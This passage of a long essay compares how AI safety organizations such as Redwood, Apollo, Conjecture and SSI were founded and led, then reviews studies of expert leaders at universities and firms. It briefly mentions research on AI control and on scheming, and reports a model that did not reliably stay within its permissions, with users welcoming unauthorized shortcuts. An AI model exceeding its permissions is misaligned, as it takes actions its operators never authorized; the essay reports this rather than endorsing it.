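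Other commenters questioned whether Redwood really lacked research ability. One considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning doctorates, though weaker at experiments, and thought he would do best working with a good experimenter. Some of the critics then raised their opinion of him. Pairing him with an experimenter would bring together two researchers, but it would not solve the management problems. Another commenter saw little use in telling Redwood to hire senior machine learning researchers when the whole field was short of them. The same commenter added that an employer who dismisses an experienced person has usually seen much more of that person's work than outsiders have.

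A member of the team that later became METR gave perhaps the most balanced reply. She said Redwood's first training camp was the best teaching she had ever experienced. She also thought Redwood had been poorly managed, partly because new organizations face hard choices and partly because of avoidable mistakes. She recommended that Shlegeris get management coaching if he continued to manage people, and that every employee get encouraging feedback at least once a week. An experienced manager would probably not have needed such basic advice.

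The critics also worried about Redwood's ties to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's four-member board, another board member was married to one of the funder's grantmakers, and many of the funder's staff worked from Redwood's office. Because the people judging Redwood knew its leaders so well, its early grants are weaker evidence that its founders were good, though these ties don't prove that Redwood got money it didn't deserve.

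### What went wrong at Redwood

Thomas was chief executive for two years and then left to run Constellation, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, which lists him as chair of Redwood's board. Shlegeris succeeded him. Both were founders with research training, but Shlegeris was more involved in the research.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt blame Redwood's mistakes on research more than management. Greenblatt thinks many of them came from "generically not being very good researchers", by which he means poor habits in deciding which projects to try first and when to give them up. Both now think Redwood shouldn't have worked on interpretability at all. Shlegeris thinks it should have made more use of its strength, which was thinking about how AI will develop and finding feasible projects that nobody else was likely to do.

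Thomas, who had been responsible for management, blamed management, while the two researchers blamed research. Each may have noticed the mistakes closest to his own work. Both explanations can also be true, because rapid hiring meant that poor research choices wasted more work. Four people who spend six months on the wrong question lose two years of work between them, while fifteen people lose seven and a half. Some of the fifteen may also lose their jobs when the organization changes course.

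Redwood's research direction probably did more damage than its management. Better managers would have treated people more considerately, but those people would still have been working on projects that the founders came to regret. The strongest argument for an operator at Redwood is that someone with experience building organizations might have refused to hire for a research agenda until a small team had tested it. However, the critics said that Thomas had described people at Open Philanthropy raising the subject of expansion with Redwood, and an operator with $10 million in the bank and an encouraging funder might well have hired just as fast.

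Redwood's training programmes complicate this judgement, because Redwood ran them well and its papers don't reflect that work. Shlegeris believes that many, maybe most, of the people who attended the first camp now work on AI safety, though he accepts that a lot of them would have done so anyway. Hobbhahn also valued these programmes, and he argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that Redwood's troubles shouldn't make funders more cautious.

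Redwood came close to disbanding even after its research had improved. After finishing their first paper on AI control, which is about preventing harm from models that nobody can fully trust, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies. Some staff were asking how secure their jobs were. Researchers can often take their best ideas to another employer, so they may be more willing than operators to give up an organization. That can be good if the work would go better elsewhere, but it makes the organization a less dependable place to work.

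### Apollo Research and its experienced founder

Marius Hobbhahn had less of a research record than the leaders Nanda had in mind. Hobbhahn's CV shows he was still writing his doctoral thesis, on a branch of machine learning unrelated to safety, when he co-founded Apollo in May 2023. For most of the previous year he had been a part-time research fellow at Epoch, which studies trends in AI. He had also taken part in an early round of MATS, where Evan Hubinger, a specialist in deceptive AI, supervised his work on the subject Apollo would take up.

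He had more practice at organizing people than his publications suggest. He led a team of 12 that put on a doctoral symposium for 100 people, spent two years as president or vice-president of a debating club, and founded a programme that introduced newcomers to senior AI experts. This work probably taught him how to get a group of busy people to finish something, though it was not much like managing a payroll. By autumn 2023, when he was 27, Prospect was describing him as one of the leaders of AI safety, and he was about to attend the UK government's summit alongside ministers and chief executives.

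The commenters who disputed whether Apollo had an experienced founder meant different things by "experienced". Chris Akin, who joined as chief operating officer around the time Apollo started, had plenty of experience running things, but Nanda had meant experience in AI safety. Nobody mentioned that Hobbhahn had spent about a year in the field, mostly doing supervised research. If that is too little, Apollo is a good counterexample to Nanda's claim about experienced co-founders. If it is enough, many MATS graduates would also qualify, and the claim would rule out very few founders.

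Apollo belongs with the organizations founded by researchers, unless Akin and Hobbhahn shared the final say. It looks like it was founded by a pair because Akin joined early.

The people directing the research still had to raise money, even with an operator there from the beginning. A chief operating officer who prepares the budget can't also defend the experiments to funders. An operator who was a full partner might have handled more of the conversations with funders, though probably not the most technical ones.

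Apollo's research direction seems to have caused less trouble, partly because Apollo tested existing models. It changed its plans within about eighteen months because of its results on scheming. Redwood took a similar time to lose faith in interpretability, but it had expanded much more by then. MIRI's leaders pursued mathematical research for years, and that work gave them far fewer chances to find out that they were wrong. An inexperienced founder may do better in parts of the field where experiments expose mistakes quickly.

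### METR, FAR.AI and LawZero

Two other organizations helped METR's founder with execution. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started METR as ARC Evals, a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in late 2023. She had attended Redwood's first training camp, and Shlegeris thinks she found it useful. By March 2023 the team had three employees and two people on work trials whom it had met through Redwood's programmes, its largest source of recruits. It also worked from Constellation, so it didn't have to find an office.

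This gave Barnes time to develop the research before METR had to support itself. A researcher without such well-connected hosts would have needed an operator sooner. METR's success is therefore better evidence for starting inside another organization than for starting alone.

Of the six organizations, FAR.AI is the clearest example of a researcher and an operator founding together. Adam Gleave, a machine learning researcher from Berkeley, founded it in 2022 with Karl Berzins, who ran operations. Early opinions of it were favourable but brief. In 2023 Redwood's critics said it could make good use of more money, and *There should be more AI safety orgs* lists it among the field's promising bets. A fund manager who replied to that post thought research organizations were well placed to seek grants from governments and from foundations outside effective altruism, and knew FAR.AI had already tried.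 These applications are slow and often fail, which makes them a natural job for an operator founder. But Gleave might instead have hired someone to write them, and the favourable opinions don't show how much difference shared leadership made.

LawZero's founder started with far more standing than the other founders did. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched it in 2025 after founding and leading Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal. Sam Ramadori, who had run the technology company BrainBox AI, became its executive director. Bengio counts as a researcher founder, but he had also led an institute for years, so if LawZero does well, supporters of researchers and supporters of operators could both cite it as evidence. It is too new for anyone to know whether its research will succeed.

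### The six compared

The last column of the table gives the factor that did most to help or harm each organization, as far as the evidence goes.

| Organization | Founder type | Operators | Direction or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Researcher, loosely | Head of operations became chief executive in 2023 | Direction: leaders lost hope in their main research |
| Redwood Research | Researchers | Research-trained founders led the organization | Direction, made more costly by fast hiring |
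| METR | Researcher | Two other organizations gave early support | Execution helped |
| Apollo Research | Researcher | Chief operating officer from about the start | Execution: fundraising took time from research |
| LawZero | Researcher who had led an institute | Executive director from a technology company | Too early to tell |
| FAR.AI | Founding pair | Co-founder | Unclear |

The table contains no organization founded by an operator alone, so it can't show whether operators do worse. Their absence may not mean much. If operators alone had founded one in five safety organizations, and every type survived equally often, six survivors picked at random would include none of theirs about a quarter of the time. The six were also not chosen at random. They are well known, and people in the field mostly hear about organizations that have attracted money and prominent researchers.

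The judgements in the last column are also rough. They rest mainly on what leaders chose to say about themselves and what critics and friends said publicly. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the result. Hobbhahn considered Redwood mostly a win, while its critics considered it a poor return on the money. MIRI and Redwood may look worse than the others partly because their leaders have been more frank.

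All six organizations have also survived. MIRI and Redwood could publish their regrets because they still had staff, money and readers. When a small group runs out of funding, its members have to look for jobs, and few will want to publish an account of their failure while they do. One of the two junior researchers whose ideas Hobbhahn wanted to fund in 2023 helped found Resolution. The other led research at Cadenza Labs, which was then looking for money to continue and is much easier to overlook.

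Some people who want to found an organization never do, so histories of nonprofits leave them out. One person who replied to *There should be more AI safety orgs* wanted to start an interpretability laboratory and had applied to several incubators and investors without success. They thought a co-founder might have helped. Another had led a machine learning team in industry and had enough research ideas to keep a handful of employees busy, but the post led to a good job offer instead of a new organization.

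## What the histories of safety companies and a government institute show

All six nonprofits depended mainly on donors, who can seldom tell within a year or two whether the research they paid for was any good. A company's customers and investors react sooner, and a government institute answers to ministers. The histories of four companies and one government institute suggest that these reactions don't correct a bad strategy, so an operator who founds a safety organization still needs good research judgement. Customers, investors and ministers gave operators plenty to do, but four of the five organizations still put accomplished researchers in charge of the science. Critics of the fifth, Conjecture, made its lack of one a central complaint.

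### Anthropic and Goodfire

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the AI company Anthropic with them in 2021. Dario, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, became Anthropic's chief executive. Daniela had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe. She became Anthropic's president and ran much of the business side. Among their co-founders, the physicist Jared Kaplan became chief science officer, Chris Olah led interpretability, and Jack Clark, a former journalist, handled policy.

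Judging by their careers, the Amodeis are a researcher and an operator. Whether they count as a founding pair depends on how they settle disagreements about money and hiring, but outsiders can see little beyond his senior title. They avoided the worst risks of finding a co-founder because, as siblings who had worked at the same company, they knew far more about each other than the strangers whom Catalyze Impact gave two months to choose a partner. They also brought several strong researchers with them, so no single founder had to judge every line of research. Few new organizations could copy any of this. Anthropic is a good example of how to divide the work, but these advantages make it hard to tell whether the division caused its success.

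Goodfire is closer to what advocates of operator founders have in mind. The company started in San Francisco in 2024 and builds products from interpretability research. Eric Ho, its chief executive, had co-founded and run RippleMatch, a recruitment start-up. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, had worked with him there. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, had done interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

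Ho needed someone who could tell which methods were promising, and he found McGrath, a scientist whose earlier work was public and whom other specialists could vouch for. That is easier than choosing between unknown candidates. McGrath also joined as a co-founder, which gave him a stronger position than a research director hired later would have had. Nanda does not object to such partnerships. But if McGrath ever thinks one project is more promising and the sales figures support another, the chief executive will have to decide which to trust.

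It is too early to say how well Goodfire has done. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists it among the "less-influential research orgs" that deserve more attention, but in the comments on the post Kidd includes its founders among his central examples of success. Both descriptions could fit a company that was little more than a year old.

### Safe Superintelligence loses its operator

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) lost its operator, Daniel Gross, after a year. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, launched the company in June 2024 with Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024). Gross, who became chief executive, had also co-founded a start-up accelerator and invested in young companies, including Conjecture.

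SSI planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so it had no customers to serve in the meantime. It still needed a lot of money, and by September 2024 it had raised $1 billion from five investors listed by SSI (2025). One of them, NFDG, was Gross's partnership with the investor Nat Friedman.

Gross left on June 29, 2025. Calcalist linked his departure to reports that Meta had tried to buy SSI, failed, and then hired him. Sutskever took over as chief executive. According to Jackson (2025), Levy rose from principal scientist to president, so researchers now held both top posts.

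In his message to staff and investors, Sutskever wrote that the technical team "continues to report to me", so he had been in charge of the research even while Gross was chief executive. He kept that control when the chief executive changed, which may be why SSI could lose a founder without visibly changing course. Nobody outside the company knows whether Gross had the final say over hiring and money.

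SSI continued to attract investment after Gross left. In 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested what it called a "substantial" sum and agreed to supply chips that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The companies didn't disclose the amount, but Singh, citing The Economist, puts it at $5 billion, which would be more than SSI raised while Gross was chief executive.

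A researcher with Sutskever's reputation can evidently raise money without an operator as chief executive. A less famous founder might have struggled, and Gross may have done the work that a new company most needs from an operator before he left. One departure is weak evidence about founders and hired managers in general. Studies of science start-ups have compared the two in much larger numbers.

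SSI also shows that having investors doesn't guarantee useful feedback. In August 2026, more than two years after the launch, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was still speculating about when SSI would reveal its "mysterious" product. SSI's investors had put in billions of dollars with no sales to judge the company by. They were relying on Sutskever's reputation, much as Coefficient Giving relied on Irving's when it funded Resolution.

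### Conjecture's founders and critics

Conjecture had a founder with operating experience but nobody with a long record in alignment research. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London company, which was announced in April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, an online group that built open versions of large language models. Leahy, who became Conjecture's chief executive, had two years of professional experience in machine learning. Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Conjecture's chief of staff had worked at McKinsey and Meta.

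The founders formed a company because they thought selling products would let them grow quickly and still leave them free to do research. They raised about $10 million in 2022. One investor, Arthur Breitman, had co-founded Tezos, so Alfour's earlier career may have helped bring in money. The staff grew from four in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, and most joined in 2022.

Conjecture's research also changed quickly. The company began with interpretability and theories about how language models work, and ran an incubator for independent researchers that seems to have missed its goals. In late 2022 it moved to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow and control. Several interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who went on to co-found Apollo Research.

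In June 2023, the anonymous critics who had assessed Redwood also assessed Conjecture. They judged that all its public research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. They thought too much of it consisted of isolated observations that nobody had tested further. They contrasted its leaders with Paul Christiano, who had produced well-known alignment research before he started his own organization.

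The critics also thought Conjecture had hired too many people before it had promising results. Start-ups usually try to stay small until they know customers want their product. The critics believed staying small mattered even more in alignment, where it is much harder to tell whether the work is going well and where a large staff will defend the projects it already has. They recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior people and look for a few senior engineers and experienced managers.

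The critics' most personal complaint was that Leahy and the company had described its aims and standing differently to different audiences. Much of the evidence for this came from confidential conversations, so readers couldn't check it. The critics, writing as Omega, later explained that they had not commented on Leahy's leadership skills. Their objection to the team's experience was that nobody on it, including Leahy, was a senior technical expert.

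Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a "hit piece". They said it criticized strategies they had already dropped, relied on private conversations they couldn't answer, and used mistakes Leahy had publicly admitted as evidence of bad character. But they agreed that the research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so. They also offered to debate anyone in public. The critics declined a debate because they didn't have time. They softened their tone and removed a few details, but kept their main claims.

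Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo with Sharkey, defended Conjecture, commenting as mariushobbhahn. He argued that people should judge a group seeking a rare big success partly on how it responds to early failures. Conjecture had responded by trying a new idea roughly every two weeks, which he thought sensible. He estimated that only about eight people had worked on its public research, so he thought it unfair to compare the output with the size of the whole staff. He also had criticisms, mainly of the leadership style and of cognitive emulation. After an exchange with another commenter, he accepted that the critics had been right to advise people against working there, though he would have worded the advice differently.

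Conjecture's history weakens the argument that an experienced operator would have kept Redwood from hiring too fast. Alfour had built up a firm before, and Conjecture still grew more than fivefold within about two years. An operator may see a growing staff as progress, particularly if investors do. The case fits the claim that poor direction does more damage than poor execution, but doesn't prove it, because Redwood's experience suggests that advice from a senior researcher might not have helped.

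In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

### What founders learn from revenue

By mid-2023 about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products, according to the critics. Its product at the time, Verbalize, turned speech into text. If it had sold well, the founders would have learned that people wanted transcription software, but not whether cognitive emulation could make an AI system safe.

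The critics believed that Conjecture had initially sought its second round of funding from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, so that it could concentrate on alignment. When most of them declined, it turned more towards venture capital. The founders had formed a company partly to protect their freedom to do research, but now they needed products that would impress investors.

The more a company's paid work overlaps with the work that makes AI safer, the more its revenue helps. Suppose an interpretability company wants to find out whether models hide their goals, which no customer will pay for, and a client offers $1 million for a tool that explains why a model gives wrong answers. If 80 percent of the work is the same, the sale pays for most of the safety research. If only 10 percent is the same, the sale keeps the company in business but takes its researchers away from that question.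 The accounts show $1 million either way, so someone with research judgement has to estimate the overlap and have enough power to turn the client down.

Geoff Ralston argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that the overlap between profit and safety is sometimes large. Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, now runs a fund for safety start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the claim. He compares these start-ups with cybersecurity, an industry he values at $300 billion, because people use online services only when they trust them. His fund has backed one company that verifies where a customer's AI systems are running and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. Customers can judge such products fairly well, and an operator would be a natural founder for a company that sells them. But even Ralston thinks profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers,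 such as misaligned AI that threatens human survival.

Customers can also want something that makes a system less safe. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't stay within its permissions reliably enough. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones. Users notice at once when a model gives up, but they may welcome an unauthorized shortcut until it causes trouble.

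A company can resist this pressure, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it did so "at a real competitive cost". This is the company's own account, given in an argument for common standards that would also bind its competitors.

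Conjecture's leaders thought people blamed investors too much. In their reply to the critics, they argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because those companies' leaders had always wanted to, not because the market demanded it. If they were right, a funder should worry more about what founders want than about whether they form a company or a charity. But ambition and commercial pressure can reinforce each other. Founders who want to build the most advanced models have to raise billions of dollars, and the people who provide it usually expect a return.

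Hobbhahn pointed out that individuals who invest their own money often care about more than profit, and he thought Conjecture's backers understood its mission fairly well. Former and current staff told him that Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing extinction risk. But a researcher told the critics that, by Leahy's own account, he had told investors the company was very interested in products when its main concern was safety. Hobbhahn said he couldn't tell which version was correct.

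Founders can limit investors' power when they set up the company. At Conjecture, the founders held most of the votes and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. Critics suggested that control should pass to an outside board if advanced AI seemed close or if investment exceeded a set amount. Anthropic has a related arrangement in which a trust's members own no shares but can elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Such a board can stop a sale that would damage the mission, if its members have enough research judgement to recognize one.

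### An institute founded by a government

The UK's AI Security Institute has no customers or investors. In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-founded the concert-listings company Songkick, to chair a new taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. Hogarth already knew the subject well from co-writing an annual report on the state of AI. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for developers to slow down.

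Civil servants ran the organization from day to day under Oliver Ilott, who had worked in the prime minister's office. The senior researchers who directed the science included Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, and Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Of the five histories, this one gives the most support to operators as founders. An investor and a group of civil servants started a research organization and recruited scientists who knew far more about the research than they did. But they had government help that a private founder can't expect, and that Ho didn't have when he was recruiting McGrath to Goodfire. They had funding from the start, so nobody had to spend the first year writing grant applications. The prime minister's backing also helped persuade AI companies to let the institute test their models, which gave scientists who wanted that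 access a good reason to join.

Ministers can change a research agenda too. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it put more emphasis on crime and national security and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers respond to voters, allies and the news, so a director can learn from their reactions what the government wants. Like sales figures, though, these reactions are poor evidence of whether an alignment method works. A director who knows how government works, as Ilott did, can protect researchers from some of these changes, but a scientist from a university or an AI company would probably find this hard.

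Irving and two of his colleagues left the institute for Resolution in 2026. An operator with enough money and influence can hire a leading scientist, but a funder may later offer that scientist an organization of their own.

### Which organizations count as examples

Habryka began his reply to Kidd by asking whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. His next example was Mechanize, a company founded by former Epoch researchers that makes training environments for AI models. Kidd answered with 16 organizations, nearly all small research or field-building groups, including Redwood, METR, Apollo and MATS. He named only one of the four companies described above, Goodfire.

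Kidd and Habryka were partly answering different questions. Kidd listed founders he considered successful at AI safety, while Habryka asked which founders with roots in the field had affected the world most. Someone could therefore put Anthropic first on Habryka's list while thinking it did great harm. Because Anthropic mainly builds AI models, they could also leave it off Kidd's list even if they thought it did great good.

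Habryka also doubted that safety work at the big companies had achieved much. He thought Kimi K2, a model from a Chinese company, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, and that working at the companies had led many safety researchers to understate the risks. Kidd thought Anthropic's safety work had some value and wanted more people to do it. He disliked how fast the companies were growing, but wanted the number of safety researchers to keep up. Even so, he thought a great founder would usually do more good by starting a research group or training programme than by joining Anthropic.

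Conclusions about pairs depend on which companies are chosen as examples. The largest AI companies combined research and operating skill from early on. At OpenAI, Sutskever worked with Sam Altman, who had run Y Combinator, and Anthropic had both Amodeis. Someone who thinks these companies have made AI safer can treat them as strong evidence for putting researchers and operators together, while someone who thinks they have mainly sped up a dangerous race will conclude that the combination works and that funders should therefore be careful about whom they help to combine.

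The companies' histories also weaken the claim that research judgement keeps an organization's agenda sound. Dario Amodei was a leading researcher who had worried about AI risk for years before he founded Anthropic. In September 2026 he said the industry needed to slow down. Admirers could reply that people listened to him because he ran a leading company, while critics could reply that his company had helped create the competition he wanted to slow. Mechanize's founders were also researchers, and they chose a business whose customers want more capable models.

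Kidd's reassurance that harmful spin-offs are rare also depends on counting organizations, which gives a five-person training programme the same weight as Anthropic. If each of the roughly 150 helpful organizations he counted did one unit of good and a single large company did 200 units of harm, the field would have done net harm even though more than 99 percent of its organizations had helped.

A funder who has Kidd's examples in mind will mostly ask whether a founder can produce good research and keep a small team going. Habryka's examples are a reason to also ask what the founder would do if investors offered several billion dollars to build a more powerful model, which a funder can't learn from a list of publications or a record of good management.

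## Whether research institutions do better under expert leaders

A few well-known organizations are too small a sample to settle whether a leader needs research judgement or can leave it to someone else, but universities and technology companies offer much larger samples. Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership at a British business school, argues that institutions whose work depends on expert knowledge need expert leaders, meaning people who have excelled at that work. She has found that research tends to improve more when the leader is a widely cited scholar. But nearly all the leaders she compared were academics who had also been managers, so she could not test how a researcher with no management experience or an operator with no research experience would do.

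### British universities and their vice-chancellors

Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, followed 55 British universities and the 157 vice-chancellors, or chief executives, who led them over about twenty years. She measured each leader's scholarship by lifetime citations. Because physicists collect far more citations than historians, she divided each total by a benchmark for the leader's discipline. A physicist needed 1,832 citations to score one point, an economist 169 and a historian 35. The average score in 1992 was about 5. Leaders had earned roughly 95 percent of their citations before taking the job, so the score mostly reflects their earlier research.

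Goodall measured the universities' performance with a national exercise in which panels of academics graded the research of university departments in 1992, 1996 and 2001. The government used the grades to allocate research money. She counted the departments at each university that received one of the top three grades. The average rose from 5.8 in 1992 to 9.6 in 2001. She then checked whether leaders' scores predicted how much their universities would improve over the next four, five or nine years, because a new leader needs time to change a department.

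Over the full nine years, each extra point on the leader's score was associated with a gain of about 0.22 top-graded departments, after she controlled for the university's income and the leader's age and discipline. Leaders' scores typically differed from the average by about 7.5 points in 1992 (one standard deviation). A university whose leader scored that far above average would therefore be expected to gain about 1.6 more top-graded departments, which is a large difference given that the average university gained just under four. Still, leaders' scores on their own accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in how much universities improved. Leaders of the five universities that improved most had an average score of 13.6, compared with 3.1 for the five that improved least.

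The shorter periods gave mixed results. Goodall found a clear link between 1992 and 1996, but between 1996 and 2001 the estimate was small and she couldn't distinguish it from zero. She thinks nine years is a more realistic period for changing a university. She may be right, but the nine-year period includes the four years in which she had already found a clear link, so it doesn't independently confirm that link.

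### Why scholars might lead better

Goodall also gathered the views of 26 university heads and deans in Britain and the United States, interviewing all but one of them. They gave four reasons why good scholars might make good leaders.

The most common reason university heads gave for having scholars as leaders was credibility, because academics are more willing to follow someone who has done their kind of work. The heads also thought scholars understood a university's core work well enough to set sensible priorities and choose good people, and several spent much of their time on appointments. They said leaders have to set the standard for everyone else's research, which is hard for someone who has never met it. One former vice-chancellor asked, "How can you exhort others if you haven't done it yourself?" The last reason was that appointing a scholar shows staff, recruits and donors that the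 university values research.

An operator who founds a safety organization could gain some of these advantages by hiring a respected chief scientist, who can reassure recruits and donors even if someone else is in charge. It is harder to gain an expert's judgment of candidates and projects this way, because the operator has to choose the chief scientist without it.

However, most of the people Goodall interviewed were scholars, so they had an interest in saying that jobs like theirs should go to scholars. None of the non-academic leaders in the group made the argument about credibility. The interviews suggest how scholarship might help, but they can't show which explanation, if any, is correct.

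Leaders who don't fit the pattern are also easy to explain away. Lawrence Summers, a distinguished economist, had a short, controversial presidency at Harvard. In a column for VoxEU, Goodall suggested that his years in Washington had put him out of touch with academic values. She also conceded that he may not have been a good manager of people, which is how someone who favours operators would have explained it.

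### Citations and publication records

Department chairs are closer to most research than the head of a university is, since they hire academics and manage the daily work of colleagues in a single subject. In *Do Economics Departments Improve After They Appoint a Top Scholar as Chairperson?*, Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2017) studied 169 chairs of economics departments at 58 American universities between 1995 and 2010. They counted citations to the five most cited articles that each chair had published before taking the post. They then tracked the department's share of what American economics departments published in 11 leading journals, adjusting for article length, number of co-authors and journal quality.

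Departments whose chairs had more citations improved more. An additional 5,000 or so citations for the chair (one standard deviation) was associated with a later rise of about half a standard deviation in the department's productivity. That rise equals roughly 0.3 percentage points of the national total, of which the average department had about 1.5 percent.

This figure compares a chair with 5,000 citations to one with none. The benefit of each additional citation shrinks as the total rises. By the study's estimates, another 5,000 citations for an average chair would be associated with a rise of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the simplest version of the model, the total benefit peaks at about 15,000 citations, although only 11 chairs had more than that.

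Goodall and her co-authors also measured how much each chair had published, giving more weight to articles in better journals. After they accounted for citations, the publication record did not predict the department's later output. They had reported the same result in an earlier version of the study, *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2014).

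This complicates Goodall's explanation of the results for universities. An economist who has published many articles in good journals knows how research works and has met the standard a department sets for its staff. If that were enough to make someone a good head of department, the publication record should have helped to predict which departments would improve. Citations may reflect something narrower, such as a talent for choosing questions that other people find important, which is close to what Resolution's founders call research taste.

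But citations also make people famous, and famous scholars attract recruits whether or not they judge other people's research well. Goodall and colleagues mention a study of 255 evolutionary biology departments in which the arrival of a star researcher attracted other strong scientists, especially at mid-ranking universities. If cited chairs help by attracting recruits, a safety organization could get much of the same benefit by hiring a star and leaving someone else in charge.

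A funder couldn't easily use this measure to pick founders. Goodall and her co-authors counted citations in 2016, after the period they were studying, so their totals include citations that chairs received after taking over. They argue that a scholar's true ability may only become clear after decades. But a dean choosing a chair in 1998 couldn't see those later citations, and neither can a funder comparing young safety researchers whose best papers are a year old. A department's success may also have drawn attention to its chair's earlier work and so led to some of the citations.

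### Whether the scholars caused the improvement

Successful universities can attract distinguished scholars as leaders, so the success might precede the scholar's arrival. Goodall tested whether universities with more top departments in 1992 had leaders in 2001 who were more highly cited, and found no significant link. In the study of chairs, she and her co-authors controlled for each department's long-term trend, in case good scholars preferred to lead departments that were already improving. The link with citations remained, but they warned against treating it as proof of causation.

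These checks can't rule out that a university decides to improve its research and appoints a scholar as part of the plan. Goodall (2010), in *Why Socrates Should Be in the Boardroom in Research Universities*, describes much the same sequence, in which a governing body decides to improve research and then looks for a suitable leader. Such a board would probably also spend more on laboratories and new professors, and a less distinguished leader might have done just as well with the same support. Goodall accepts that proving the causal claim would require assigning leaders to universities at random, which no university would agree to.

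George Dennison, a former president of the University of Montana, raised other problems in his review of Goodall's book, *Socrates in the Boardroom* (Dennison 2010). He shared her preference for scholars but thought she had not made the case. Goodall had found that, among the world's top 100 universities, the higher-ranked ones had presidents whose work was cited more, but this was true only of the 51 American universities, not the other 49. Dennison wondered how a later study of British universities could confirm a pattern that had hardly appeared in Britain in the first place.

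Dennison also suspected that the universities that improved most had started with more room to improve. Goodall had tried to rule this out by controlling for the number of top departments each university had in 1992, and her result held. He wanted her to look at the proportion of departments with top grades as well, since a university with five top departments out of ten has less room to improve than one with five out of forty.

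Dennison noted that Goodall also found that 36 of 47 universities had switched between stronger and weaker scholars when they changed leaders. He asked why, if strong scholars improve a university, the weaker ones who follow them don't set it back. The alternation could also mean that boards turn to a scholar when research has been going badly. Research often recovers from a few bad years under any leader, so the scholar would get credit for a recovery that might have happened anyway.

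Dennison's most important objection is that the leaders' management experience probably mattered more than their scholarship, though he offers no data to support this. Nearly all of the roughly 400 leaders in Goodall's samples had already been deans, run large research centres or held similar posts. She measured how much they differed as scholars but not as managers.

By his count, only nine of the 157 British vice-chancellors were not academics. Goodall was therefore mostly comparing better scholars with weaker ones, all of whom had managed people. Habryka regrets that the Centre for Effective Altruism had gone many years without a leader who had research experience, but Goodall's data include hardly any leaders who lacked it.

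Goodall may also have underestimated the value of scholarship, because the data don't include management ability. Suppose that boards accept a weaker scholar only when that person is an exceptional manager. The less cited vice-chancellors would then be better managers on average, and the more cited ones would have achieved better results despite being weaker managers. Without a measure of management ability, nobody can tell whether Goodall's estimate is too high or too low.

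Some of the most successful vice-chancellors left much of the research strategy to other people. At Bristol, the mathematician John Kingman appointed an eminent geographer, Nigel Thrift, who chaired the research assessment panel during the years when the university improved most. At Cardiff, the chemist Brian Smith worked with a renowned psychologist as his deputy for research. So a leader can delegate research judgement, at least when the leader is a distinguished scholar who can recognize another. Goodall's data include too few non-academic leaders to show whether such leaders would have chosen deputies equally well.

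### Management practices

People who favour operators can point to a study that measured management directly at British universities. In *Herding cats?*, McCormack, Propper and Smith (2013) collected information on 248 departments at 112 universities, mostly by interviewing the heads of psychology, computer science, business and English departments, and also included human resources departments. They scored each department on 17 practices, such as mentoring junior staff, reviewing performance and responding when people do well or badly, using a questionnaire other researchers had developed for manufacturers. Departments with higher scores did better at both research and teaching, even after allowing for their resources and past performance.

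Most of this link came from incentives, which include how a department recruits and keeps good people. Setting targets made no measurable difference. Management within the department also mattered more than university-wide management. If the same is true of safety organizations, an operator will help research most by recruiting and keeping good researchers, and least by writing plans and targets.

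McCormack and his co-authors can't rule out that something they didn't observe improved both management and research. Their findings also don't show that professional managers should be in charge, because the study didn't measure leadership and the heads of British university departments are usually academics, some of whom evidently manage well.

The findings may even fit with Goodall's. The university heads she interviewed said they influenced research largely through appointments, so a highly cited chair may just be better at hiring. Goodall and her co-authors didn't measure management practices, and McCormack and colleagues didn't measure department heads' citations. Someone who measured both in the same departments could find out whether a leader's scholarship still matters once a department hires well.

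### Chief executives who are inventors

Technology companies make a better comparison, because many of them have chief executives who have never done research. Islam and Zein searched American patent records for the names of 935 chief executives of listed high-technology companies (*Companies led by inventors produce better innovations*, 2019). About one company in five had an inventor in charge. In the full study, *Inventor CEOs* (2020), they report that companies filed more patents, and more valuable ones, in the technologies where their chief executive had worked as an inventor. Innovation quality was highest when the chief executive's own inventions had been influential.

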